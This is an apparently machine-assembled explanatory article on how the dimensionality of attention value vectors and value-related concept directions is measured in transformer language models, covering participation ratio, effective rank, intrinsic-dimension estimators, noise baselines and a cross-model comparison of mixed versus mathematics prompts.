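# How the dimensionality and domain sensitivity of value representations differ across transformer language models

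## What are value representations, and what does their dimensionality mean?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which each layer revises. The term "value representations" refers to some of these vectors and to some directions among them. Their dimensionality is the number of directions along which a set of them actually varies. Vectors of a thousand numbers can vary along as many as a thousand directions, but those a model produces for a given set of texts may vary along hundreds of directions or almost entirely along one.

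Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes from its internal numbers. This is easier when texts fall almost on a line, because each text then has a single position on it, which may correlate with the topic, the tone, or the model's uncertainty about the next word. Published measurements of the spread differ between models, and for a single model they change with the subject of the texts. Interpreting these differences requires some technical concepts and a careful definition of "value".

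### One token through one layer

Each token in a transformer has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the token "creature" comes at the end of "A scared, winged creature". Its stream starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector that is the same whatever the surrounding words. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream after any layer is the sum of the embedding and every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions.

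Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Before either block reads the stream, a normalisation step puts the stream's numbers on a standard scale, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), normalised after each block instead. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern models consistently normalise before each block. Some, such as Llama 2, don't subtract the mean. Below, x is the normalised copy of the stream that a block reads.

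The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head has three learned matrices and multiplies x by each of them:

- the query, q = W_Q x
- the key, k = W_K x
- the value, v = W_V x

The head computes the dot product of the query of "creature" with the key of every token up to and including "creature". It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose "scared" has the value vector (2, 0) and receives weight 0.5, "winged" has (0, 2) and receives 0.4, and "creature" has (1, 1) and receives 0.1. The weighted sum is (1.1, 0.9). A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the vector already there for "creature". That vector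 now carries some information about being scared and winged, which makes "fled" more likely than "debated" as the next word.

Queries and keys determine the attention weight each token's value vector receives, and the attention head sums the weighted value vectors. A token's value vector does not depend on the attention weights in its own layer, so context affects it only through what earlier layers have added to x, the token's vector in the residual stream.

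The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies x by one matrix to get a longer vector (2,048 numbers from 512 in the original transformer), applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the block combines the information attention has brought in and retrieves associated knowledge. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Predictive entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, is calculated from these probabilities.

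### Three things called "value"

In attention, "value" is a technical term unrelated to worth or morals. The vector (2, 0) that "scared" passed on above is a value vector. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) study such vectors in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*. For each prompt, they take the final token's value vectors from all heads in the last layer and join them end to end into one long vector.

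*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "value vectors", but for directions in the residual stream that represent human values. It covers the ten values in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including power, security, benevolence and tradition. The benevolence vector, for example, points from the activations (the model's internal numbers) for answers that do not express benevolence towards the activations for answers that do.

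An evaluative direction is a more general direction along which a model separates good from bad, or support from opposition, whatever the kind of goodness. "The soup was lovely" and "The nurse was kind" would both lie towards the same end, although the first is about taste and the second is about character.

The word "value" also has other meanings in research on language models. In *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), it comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the future reward expected from it. Their axis tracks how likely the model's current attempt is to succeed. When they trained models to prefer a certain word, the reading rose on that word in the model's own answers but not in the user's message. They consider this consistent with an axis that represents the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than the desirability of the word.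 Ferrando and colleagues describe another usage, in which the rows of the feed-forward block's second matrix are "values" in a kind of memory store.

A search for "value vectors" therefore returns work on both attention value vectors and directions that represent human values. Adding a model's name does little to separate them, because Agarwal and colleagues and Han and colleagues both study models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The two kinds of vector belong to different spaces and differ in number. Seventy-five prompts give 75 joined attention value vectors, while ten human values give ten directions per layer, each derived from a large pool of answers. Finding that the 75 vectors lie almost on a line would not show how the ten directions are arranged.

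### A concept vector from six sentences

Human-value vectors and evaluative directions are both concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent a concept. They rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a property such as furriness as a direction, so an input's position along that direction reflects how strongly the property is present in the input. The common way to find such a direction is to take a difference of means. In a simple example with invented activations, a model whose residual stream has only two numbers processes three positive and three negative sentences.

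| Sentence | Activation | Score along (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was lovely. | (4, 2) | 14 |
| The nurse was kind. | (5, 1) | 16 |
| The trip went well. | (3, 3) | 12 |
| The soup was foul. | (1, 1) | 4 |
| The nurse was cruel. | (2, 0) | 6 |
| The trip went badly. | (0, 2) | 2 |

The positive sentences average (4, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the concept vector, (3, 1). A sentence's score is three times its first number plus its second. The midpoint between the two averages scores 9, and every positive sentence scores above that and every negative one below. A new sentence with activation (3, 2) would score 11, which is on the positive side.

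The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. Here soup, nurse and trip appear once on each side, so they cancel. If all the positive sentences had been about soup and all the negative ones about trips, the subtraction would have produced a direction that mixes praise with food, and the mixture could not be detected from the numbers alone. Han and colleagues start from 26,334 real user queries, have another model sort the answers into those that express a given value and those that do not, average the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtract the group means. Instead of matched pairs, they rely on the number and variety of the prompts to average out chance differences in topic.

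### Clouds and their principal directions

Without their labels, the six activations are a cloud of points centred at (2.5, 1.5). The variance of the cloud in a given direction is the points' average squared distance from the centre, measured along that direction. It is about 2.92 along the first coordinate and about 0.92 along the second, for a total of about 3.83.

Principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on for every dimension of the space. The variances along these principal directions add up to the total. In the example, the strongest direction lies about two degrees off the first axis and holds 76 per cent of the variance. If the second coordinate had a tenth of its spread, that share would pass 99 per cent, and one number would describe each point almost as well as two.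 This is collapse, the state in which one or two directions hold most of the variance. Collapse does not imply that the model works badly. The usual summaries of how variance is distributed are the share in the top one or two directions and the participation ratio, a count of effective dimensions.

The concept vector (3, 1) lies 18 degrees off the first axis, so it is not the strongest principal direction, although both come from the same six points. A difference of means depends on labels that a researcher has chosen, while principal component analysis uses no labels and finds the direction of greatest variance, which may reflect sentence length or punctuation. A paper that reports a dominant direction therefore needs separate evidence for what that direction represents.

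### What a domain is

In this literature, a domain is the subject the prompts come from. Agarwal and colleagues draw their mixed set of prompts from encyclopaedia articles, news, fiction, code and general-knowledge questions, and compare it with sets drawn from a single subject such as mathematics, coding or philosophy. Drawing all prompts from one subject is called domain restriction. It changes the inputs, and therefore the cloud of representations, while the model's weights stay the same.

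Geometry depends on domain if the shape or orientation of the cloud changes with the subject. A change of shape is easy to misread because each direction's share of the variance depends on the variance along the others. For example, if a mixed set of prompts has variances of 4, 3 and 3 along three directions, the strongest direction holds 40 per cent of the total. If restricting the prompts to mathematics changes the variances to 4, 0.5 and 0.5, that direction holds 80 per cent, although its own variance is unchanged. The other two directions may have represented the difference between news and code, which is absent from a set of mathematics problems. We would expect some narrowing like this in almost any system that represents subject matter, so it is more informative to measure how much narrowing occurs and which direction still has substantial variance.

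The direction of a concept vector may depend on the domain it is computed from. To test this, one can compute a good-versus-bad direction from restaurant reviews and another from court rulings, then measure the angle between them. A small angle would suggest that both domains share one direction.

### How model designs differ

In multi-head attention (MHA), the original design, every head computes its own keys and values. A model must keep the keys and values for all earlier tokens in memory and load them again for each new token, which slows generation. Most of the variants were designed to reduce this memory use and loading.

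*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention (GQA), which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one shared key head and one shared value head. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 32 query heads but 8 key heads and 8 value heads. Most large models now use this design, according to *HydraHead* (2026).

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses x into a vector c with far fewer entries, stores c, and rebuilds the keys and values of all heads from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes the input as h, so c = W^DKV h and v = W^UV c. A layer's value vectors, concatenated across heads, therefore cannot span more dimensions than c has entries. This limit does not confine them to a line unless c has very few entries.

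Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to the most recent tokens, up to 4,096 in *Mistral 7B* (2023). Information can still travel further because each layer can pass it along by another window's length, giving a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens at the last layer. Models in the same family don't always share this design. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) notes that the later Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 does not use a sliding window.

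Mixture-of-experts layers replace the single network in the feed-forward block with many, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. These layers don't change the matrix W_V, so they can affect attention value vectors only through the residual stream.

### What a difference between models could tell us

Suppose two models process the same prompts, and one model's cloud of points is nearly a line while the other's is broad. If the measurement is sound, the two models distribute variance differently over those prompts. Researchers cannot compare the models' directions number by number, because each model learns its own coordinates and the seventh number in one has no counterpart in the other. They can compare shares of variance and the angles between directions within each model.

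The cause of any gap between the three models is much harder to identify, because they differ in several ways that could each account for it. Pythia-410M and Phi-2 both use MHA, but Phi-2 is more than six times as large and was trained on curated, textbook-like text, while Pythia was trained on a broad public corpus. Llama-3.2-1B differs from both in size, training data and attention design.

Two models could also compute the same function and still differ in the dimensionality of their attention value vectors. This is because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, W_V and W_O act on the residual stream only as a product. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every value vector by ten and dividing the matching weights in W_O by ten leaves every output unchanged but makes the cloud of value vectors far more elongated. Agarwal and colleagues rescale each coordinate to equal variance,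 which undoes this stretch but not one along a direction that is not aligned with a coordinate axis.

Activations can vary a lot along a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to remove it from the activations (ablation) or push the activations along it, and see whether the model's output changes.

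## How is dimensionality measured, and what would chance produce?

Most measures of dimensionality start from the variances along the principal directions. These variances, written λ1, λ2 and so on from largest to smallest, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the full list is called the spectrum. Dividing each λ by the total gives that direction's share of the variance, p. Each measure reduces the spectrum to one number in a different way, and the results can differ tenfold for the same vectors. The formulas apply to any set of vectors, including attention value vectors and the residual stream.

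### One spectrum, several answers

Suppose one direction holds 50 per cent of the variance and fifty others hold 1 per cent each. The PC1 share is 50 per cent and the PC1+PC2 share is 51 per cent. These shares are easy to interpret, but they do not measure how the remaining 49 per cent is spread. It could lie along 49 directions or thousands without changing either share.

Another common measure is the number of components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. Here that takes 41 components, the strongest direction and forty of the small ones. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since one component would be enough for 50 per cent.

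The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

PR = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …) = 1 / (p1² + p2² + …)

If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR equals D. In the example, PR is 1 / (0.25 + 50 × 0.0001), or about 3.9. Squaring gives most of the weight to large shares, so the fifty small directions barely affect the result even though they hold half the variance. PR always lies between 1/p1 and 1/p1², so a PC1 share of 50 per cent implies a value between 2 and 4. Readers can use these bounds to check papers that report both numbers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the top components, taken up to the number given by PR, typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. In this example, the top four explain only 53 per cent.

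Effective rank is the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p). Like PR, it equals D when D directions have equal shares, but it gives small shares more weight. It is about 14 for the example.

Some papers apply these formulas to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) does this in the measure it introduces, an effective rank for comparing image models trained without labels. In the example, taking square roots reduces the gap between the large direction and a small one from fifty-fold to about seven-fold, which raises the effective rank to 45. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) also reports "RankMe" but computes it from variances, which would give 14. The participation ratio has the same ambiguity. *Prediction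 horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) computes it from singular values for a regression matrix, which in the example would give 33 instead of 3.9.

The table adds a second, more collapsed spectrum, with 90 per cent of the variance along one direction and 0.2 per cent along each of fifty others.

| Measure | 50% + fifty at 1% | 90% + fifty at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
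| PC1 share | 50% | 90% |
| PC1+PC2 share | 51% | 90.2% |
| Components for 90% of variance | 41 | 1 |
| Participation ratio, from variances | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Participation ratio, from singular values | 33 | 10 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 14 | 2.0 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 45 | 29 |

A cloud of points can have an effective rank of 29 even when 90 per cent of its variance lies along one line, so an effective rank of that size does not rule out collapse. Garrido and colleagues also warn against using RankMe to compare different training methods, because rank is only one factor in performance.

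The spectral decay rate, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variances fall. It assumes a power law, in which the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^−α. With 1,000 directions, PC1 holds 13 per cent of the variance when α = 1 and 61 per cent when α = 2. Li and colleagues find that language-model activations have heavy-tailed spectra of roughly this kind, and note that α, unlike effective rank, does not change with the width of the model. The measure is much less useful when the spectrum is not a power law. In the first example, the variance drops fifty-fold after the first direction and then stays flat, so the fitted α would depend mostly on which directions the researcher included. Garrido and colleagues similarly object that the assumptions behind α-ReQ fail when representations collapse.

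### Distances and angles

Principal component analysis counts straight directions, so it overstates the dimensionality of curved shapes. A circle, for example, has a PC1 share of 50 per cent and a participation ratio of 2, yet a single number, the angle, specifies any point on it. Intrinsic dimension is meant to count the coordinates needed to describe the data locally, so it should be one for a circle.

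The usual estimators infer it from distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. In d dimensions the number grows as the radius to the power d, so in high dimensions a point's second neighbour is hardly further away than its first. The maximum-likelihood estimate at a point x, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it, is

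d(x) = 1 / [ (1/(k−1)) × Σ ln(T_k / T_i) ], summed over i = 1 to k−1

where T_i is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour. Researchers then combine the estimates from all points. TwoNN uses only the first two neighbours, and an average log ratio of 0.1 between their distances indicates about ten dimensions. GRIDE compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, and so measures the cloud at a coarser scale.

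These estimates can be too low or too high. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimators underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows sharply as the true dimension rises. In simulations by Chun and colleagues, TwoNN substantially overestimated the dimension of noisy data, because noise spreads points in every direction at short range.

Average cosine similarity measures how closely vectors point the same way, which is not quite the same as dimensionality. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared offset of length 10 and an individual random part of length 1. The average cosine is about 0.99, even though the individual parts may vary along hundreds of directions. The average can also be zero when all the vectors lie on one line, because vectors pointing both ways from the origin have cosines of +1 and −1 that can cancel. Some researchers therefore average absolute values instead.

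### The share of variance that noise puts on one direction

If coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the baseline for the PC1 share is 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates, provided there are far more prompts than coordinates. For 1,024 coordinates, this is about 0.1 per cent. After centring, 75 prompts span at most 74 directions, so PC1 must hold at least 1/74 of the sample variance, or 1.4 per cent. With 15 prompts, the minimum is 7.1 per cent.

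Noise also divides the variance unequally among those directions. By chance, the sample varies more along some directions than others, and principal component analysis picks out those with the most variance. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the resulting spectrum can look low-dimensional even when the underlying distribution is the same in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the spread of these sample variances when the numbers of samples and coordinates are both large.

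For the largest one, *Sequential detection of low-rank changes using extreme eigenvalues* (2017) gives the limit as (1 + √(d/n))² for n samples with unit variance in each of d coordinates. The total variance is about d, and dividing by it gives the expected share:

PC1 share from noise ≈ (1/√d + 1/√n)²

Centring reduces the effective sample size n by one, to 74 for 75 prompts and 14 for 15 prompts. With 1,024 coordinates, the formula gives 2.2 per cent for 75 prompts and 8.9 per cent for 15. Without the correction for centring, the second figure would be 8.4 per cent. In finite samples the average is slightly below the limit, a gap that *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) describes as a finite-size effect.

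Agarwal and colleagues used 75 prompts and gave a baseline of about 5 per cent for Gaussian vectors. For Pythia-410M, one of their models, the joined attention value vector has 1,024 coordinates, and the formula gives 5 per cent at about 28 prompts. Their baseline is therefore too high for 75 prompts, which made their comparison stricter than necessary, and it would be too low for 15. The noise share depends much less on the width of the model than on the number of prompts. With 75 prompts, it is 2.6 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 coordinates, and 1.8 per cent for Phi-2, which has 2,560.

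A model counted as having the expected structure if PC1, or PC1 and PC2 together, explained more than 30 per cent of the variance. In pure noise, the top two components together would explain roughly 4 per cent with 75 prompts and 17 per cent with 15, so noise alone would not pass at either sample size.

Small samples in fewer dimensions can produce much larger shares. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* describes three simulated samples, each with ten observations of ten independent variables with variance 1. The largest variance along any direction was 2.91, 3.40 and 3.50 in the three samples, or about a third of the total of roughly ten. To judge an observed value, a researcher needs the whole distribution of values that noise produces, which the Tracy–Widom law approximates for Gaussian data.

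Parallel analysis gives a baseline without assuming that the data are Gaussian. It shuffles each coordinate's observed values across prompts, which removes the correlations between coordinates but keeps the variance of each. Repeating the shuffle many times and recomputing the PC1 share each time shows what chance would produce for that model and number of prompts. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) replaces the shuffles with a limit calculated from the coordinates' variances.

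Beating either baseline shows only that some coordinates are correlated, which can be true in a network that has learned nothing. Agarwal and colleagues found this when they computed cosine similarity between the columns of key matrices. Before training, the columns of a matrix had an average absolute cosine of 0.35 to 0.45, far above what independent random vectors would give. They estimate the value for random vectors as √(2/(πd)) and quote a range of 0.02 to 0.04 for widths from 1,024 to 4,096, but the formula gives 0.025 at 1,024 and 0.012 at 4,096. Their trained matrices mostly score between 0.034 and 0.18, lower than before training but higher than random vectors.

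### Correcting the participation ratio for small samples

The participation ratio (PR) for n prompts cannot exceed n − 1, which is 74 for 75 prompts and 14 for 15. It starts to underestimate dimensionality well before it reaches that limit. For centred vectors of equal length, the PR is one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. These self-pairings always have a squared cosine of 1, however varied the prompts are. With 75 prompts, they make up one pair in 75 and add 1/75 to the average, which lowers the PR.

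Chun and colleagues derive a general approximation for this bias. For P prompts, Q recorded coordinates and a true value γ, the expected value of 1/PR is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, assuming that all three are large and that the vectors have roughly equal lengths. Researchers can record every coordinate in a language model, so only the number of prompts biases the estimate. If the true value over all prompts is 50, then 75 prompts give about 30 and 15 prompts give about 12. For the spectrum with a true value of 3.9, the same approximation gives 3.7 and 3.1. Small samples therefore lower high values much more than low ones, which makes broad clouds look closer to collapsed ones than they are.

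A similar calculation for 1,024 coordinates of pure noise gives a PR of about 69 with 75 prompts and 13.8 with 15. A PR of 13 would therefore indicate strong structure with 75 prompts but almost none with 15.

In both the numerator and the denominator of PR, the correction leaves out terms in which a prompt appears more than once. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased. In simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

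Another test of the corrected estimate used a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates per layer and the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When the dimensionality was recalculated with fewer sentences, the usual estimate fell, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low at every layer but still showed roughly which layers had more dimensions. A small sample can therefore be good enough for ranking layers within a model even if it gives the wrong number of dimensions.

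### Choices to fix before comparing models

A fair comparison uses the same kind of vector and a comparable layer in every model. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured the participation ratio of the residual stream in five 12-layer GPT-2-class models and found that it was about ten in the middle layers and seventy or more in the last layer.

Token position can matter more than either. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the PC1 share of GPT-2's activations is 97 per cent over all tokens but 4 per cent without the first token of each sequence, where massive activations occur. In Pythia-160M, excluding the first token lowers the share only from 92 to 88 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues, Li and colleagues and most studies of intrinsic dimension use only the last token of each text, because only that token can carry information from the whole text.

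Researchers can measure the residual stream before or after normalisation. If one vector in a hundred is twenty times as long as the others, it contributes about 80 per cent of the total squared length before normalisation. After normalisation, all the vectors have similar lengths, so it contributes about 1 per cent. Researchers do not have this choice for attention value vectors in models that normalise before each block.

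Centring subtracts each coordinate's average over the prompts. Without it, the shared offset in the cosine example would count as a direction that accounts for 99 per cent of the total. Chun and colleagues distinguish centring from subtracting each prompt's average over its coordinates, which generally gives a different dimensionality.

Standardising also rescales every coordinate to the same variance. Suppose one of a hundred independent coordinates has variance 100 and the others have variance 1. With unlimited data, standardising lowers the PC1 share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent and raises the participation ratio from about 4 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues standardise, whereas Li and colleagues only centre the data, so their results are not directly comparable.

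Studies use very different numbers of inputs. Agarwal and colleagues use 75 prompts, Li and colleagues 15,000, and Garrido and colleagues 25,600 images. How researchers choose the prompts also matters. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a model's predictive entropy on 1,000 candidates, sorted them into five equal bands by entropy, and drew 15 from each. The same procedure can select different prompts for another model, because two models can be uncertain about different texts.

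### How intrinsic dimension changes with depth

Studies of how dimensionality changes with depth mostly measure the residual stream, not attention value vectors or directions for human values. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension in five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. They used the last-token representations of 20-token sequences, in samples of 10,000 sequences. The estimated dimensions were on the order of ten, in a space of 4,096 coordinates.

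Intrinsic dimension peaked between about layers 7 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT-6.7B. The peak was much lower for shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so it depends on both training and coherent input. At the peak, simple classifiers could recover syntactic and semantic properties from the activations but did poorly on surface properties such as sentence length. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the model forms an abstract description of the text in these layers.

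Later work has reproduced the peak with other models and estimators. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports the same peak in various open-weight models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the TwoNN peak between 19 and 22 in all six of its models, although their widths range from 768 to 2,048. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds the middle peak in every model it tests, and a second peak near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

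The choice of texts can change these estimates considerably. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's representations of texts ending in nouns with those of texts ending in prepositions. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When each group had 25 words and 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

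This happens because the estimator compares each text with its k nearest neighbours, and texts that end in the same word form clusters. If each word has more than k texts, the estimator measures variation within one word's cluster, but if each has fewer, it has to include texts that end in other words and starts to measure the space between clusters. For N texts, the switch begins at N/k different words, or about 78 for 10,000 texts and k = 128. Osman and colleagues confirmed this in eight models, from Pythia-410M to Pythia-12B. They suggest that texts from a technical domain may also cluster more tightly than general text, which would affect comparisons between domains.

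The middle peak appeared on both sides of the switch, so it does not depend on this feature of the sample. A sharp second peak appeared in the late layers only for samples at the switch, and the researchers regard it as an artefact. This makes the late peaks in other studies weaker evidence about the models, though it does not prove that those peaks are artefacts.

Schulte and Rügamer also question how the middle peak is interpreted. In mathematics, the dimension at a point describes how the amount of data within a radius shrinks as the radius approaches zero. A map that can stretch distances only by a limited factor cannot increase this dimension, so it cannot turn a line into a surface. They argue that almost all neural networks consist of such maps, which means the true dimension can stay the same or fall from layer to layer but never rise. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of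 Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The strict definition is of little use for a language model, because finite texts from a finite vocabulary produce separate points, which have dimension zero. The peak is reproducible and describes how activations are spaced at the scale of the sample, but the evidence does not show that it counts the model's internal variables.

Linear measures give different profiles of dimensionality across layers. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applies principal component analysis to the feed-forward layers of 58 models. In 76 per cent of them, the middle third of the layers has a higher average dimensionality, relative to width, than the first and last thirds. The trained Qwen2.5-3B shows this pattern, but a randomly initialised version does not. Chun and colleagues likewise found that the participation ratio of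 Llama 3's residual stream rises towards the middle layers and then falls. Oskin's GPT-2-class models have the opposite profile, with the fewest dimensions in the middle and the most at the end. His models are much smaller, and he trained them himself on web text. Chun and colleagues used only the last tokens of translated sentences. Running both sets of models on the same texts and token positions would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

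## How much do attention value vectors differ between models and prompt domains?

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal and colleagues) provides the main evidence, applying one protocol to the attention value vectors of several language models. With prompts from mixed subjects, the two directions with the most variance account for between 14 and nearly 100 per cent of the total, depending on the model. Restricting the prompts to mathematics raises that share by more than 20 percentage points in most of the models and hardly changes it in two. However, the paper contains conflicting figures for some models, so the differences are less certain than its confidence intervals suggest. None of these measurements concerns human values or a good-versus-bad direction.

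### Small models with a known right answer

The comparison grew out of experiments on very small transformers in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025). The models were trained on artificial tasks, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", in which the correct probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. The paper used artificial tasks because nobody can calculate how uncertain a model should be about the next word of ordinary text, such as a news article.

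In one task, each sequence has its own one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. After 12 pairs, eight equally likely outputs remain, so the correct entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. After 16 pairs, four remain and the correct entropy is 2 bits. A model can't succeed by memorising the matchings, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

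Another task uses a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. This one has five states and five symbols. Each sequence has new transition and emission probabilities, which the transformer reads in a header before the symbols. The transformer then has to track how likely each state is.

A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy on the matching task to within 0.003 bits on average. A feed-forward network of similar size, without attention, was wrong by 1.85 bits. On the hidden-state task, a nine-layer transformer had an average error of 0.000075 bits on 20-step sequences, the length used in training. At 50 steps the error was only 0.029 bits, so the model had probably learned a general procedure.

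Elsewhere in the same paper, a transformer has an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task, about 650 times that of the better transformer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to a smaller model, but the sizes they give are nearly the same, at 2.7 million parameters for the worse model and 2.68 million for the better one. Even the larger error is well below the feed-forward network's 0.40 bits, so both transformers learned the task.

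The attention value vectors of these small transformers lay close to a line, and a vector's position along it followed the entropy of the correct answer. *Geometric Scaling* (Agarwal et al.) reports that the first principal component explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variance and the first two together explained 88 to 95 per cent, which implies a participation ratio of about 1.2 to 1.4. These figures are the baseline for comparison with the larger models.

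Correct inference does not require such a line, though. In the matching task, the number of remaining outputs determines the entropy, but the model also has to represent which outputs remain, and a position on a line can't encode that. The residual stream or the value vectors of other tokens must carry that information. In the hidden-state task, beliefs about the five states take four numbers to specify, since the five probabilities add up to one. Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, an architecture without attention, on this task. Its final-layer representations formed five clusters, one for each state, and its average error was 0.024 bits. A language model could therefore handle uncertainty well even if its value vectors are far from a line.

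### From the small tasks to language models

Every sequence in a wind tunnel poses the same kind of problem, so a wind tunnel is an extreme case of domain restriction. Agarwal and colleagues expected prompts on mixed subjects to make a language model use several kinds of inference and spread its value vectors over several directions. They expected the vectors to fall closer to a line when the prompts all came from one subject.

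To test this, they ran a separate principal component analysis for each model on the standardised, joined value vectors from its 75 mixed prompts, then did the same with mathematics prompts.

For three of the models, they also recalculated the shares on many random resamples of the prompts (bootstrapping) and reported the average with a 95 per cent interval. The interval estimates how much the result depends on which prompts were in the set. It doesn't cover the effect of taking prompts from other sources or scaling the coordinates differently.

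The sources of the mixed prompts are unclear because the paper gives two different lists. One runs from encyclopaedia articles to general-knowledge questions. The other, in the section with the main comparison, names mathematics, coding, philosophy and general knowledge. If the second list is right, the mixed set already contains mathematics and may contain no news or fiction. The measured effect is a difference between two sets of prompts, so a more varied mixed set would leave more room for narrowing.

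The wording of the restricted prompts may also matter. For future work, the researchers propose moving "beyond templated prompts" to arbitrary texts from a single domain. If the mathematics prompts share a template, they share much of their wording, which could narrow the cloud without any change in the kind of inference. The main comparison restricts prompts only to mathematics, so it can't show whether philosophy or code would have the same effect.

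### Mixed prompts against mathematics

The first version of the paper, dated 27 December 2025, covers models from the Pythia, Phi, Llama and Mistral families. A 2026 revision adds Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table gives the PC1+PC2 share in per cent, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets where the paper has them. The Pythia-12B and Mistral figures are rounded and come from the first version, which gives ranges for the three Mistral models together.

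| Model | Attention | Mixed prompts | Mathematics | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | MHA | 99.7 (99.6–99.8) | 99.9 (99.8–100.0) | +0.2 |
| Phi-2 | MHA | 60.6 (57.5–63.7) | 63.5 (60.0–67.0) | +2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GQA | 51.4 (49.3–53.5) | 73.6 (70.1–77.1) | +22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 21.1 | 48.1 | +27.0 |
| Pythia-12B | MHA | about 19 | about 90 | about +71 |
| Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mixtral-8×7B | GQA, sliding window | about 15–20 | about 80–90 | about +60 to +75 |
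| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MLA | 14.1 | 39.1 | +25.0 |

With mixed prompts, the first two principal components (PC1+PC2) explain almost all the variance in Pythia-410M but only about a seventh in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The gap is just as large in effective dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, which is about 1.5 for Pythia-410M, at least 9 for Qwen2.5-7B and at least 14 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The two lower bounds are calculated from the PC1+PC2 share. When that share is below 50 per cent, the participation ratio must be at least 2 divided by the share, because no later component can explain more variance than the second.

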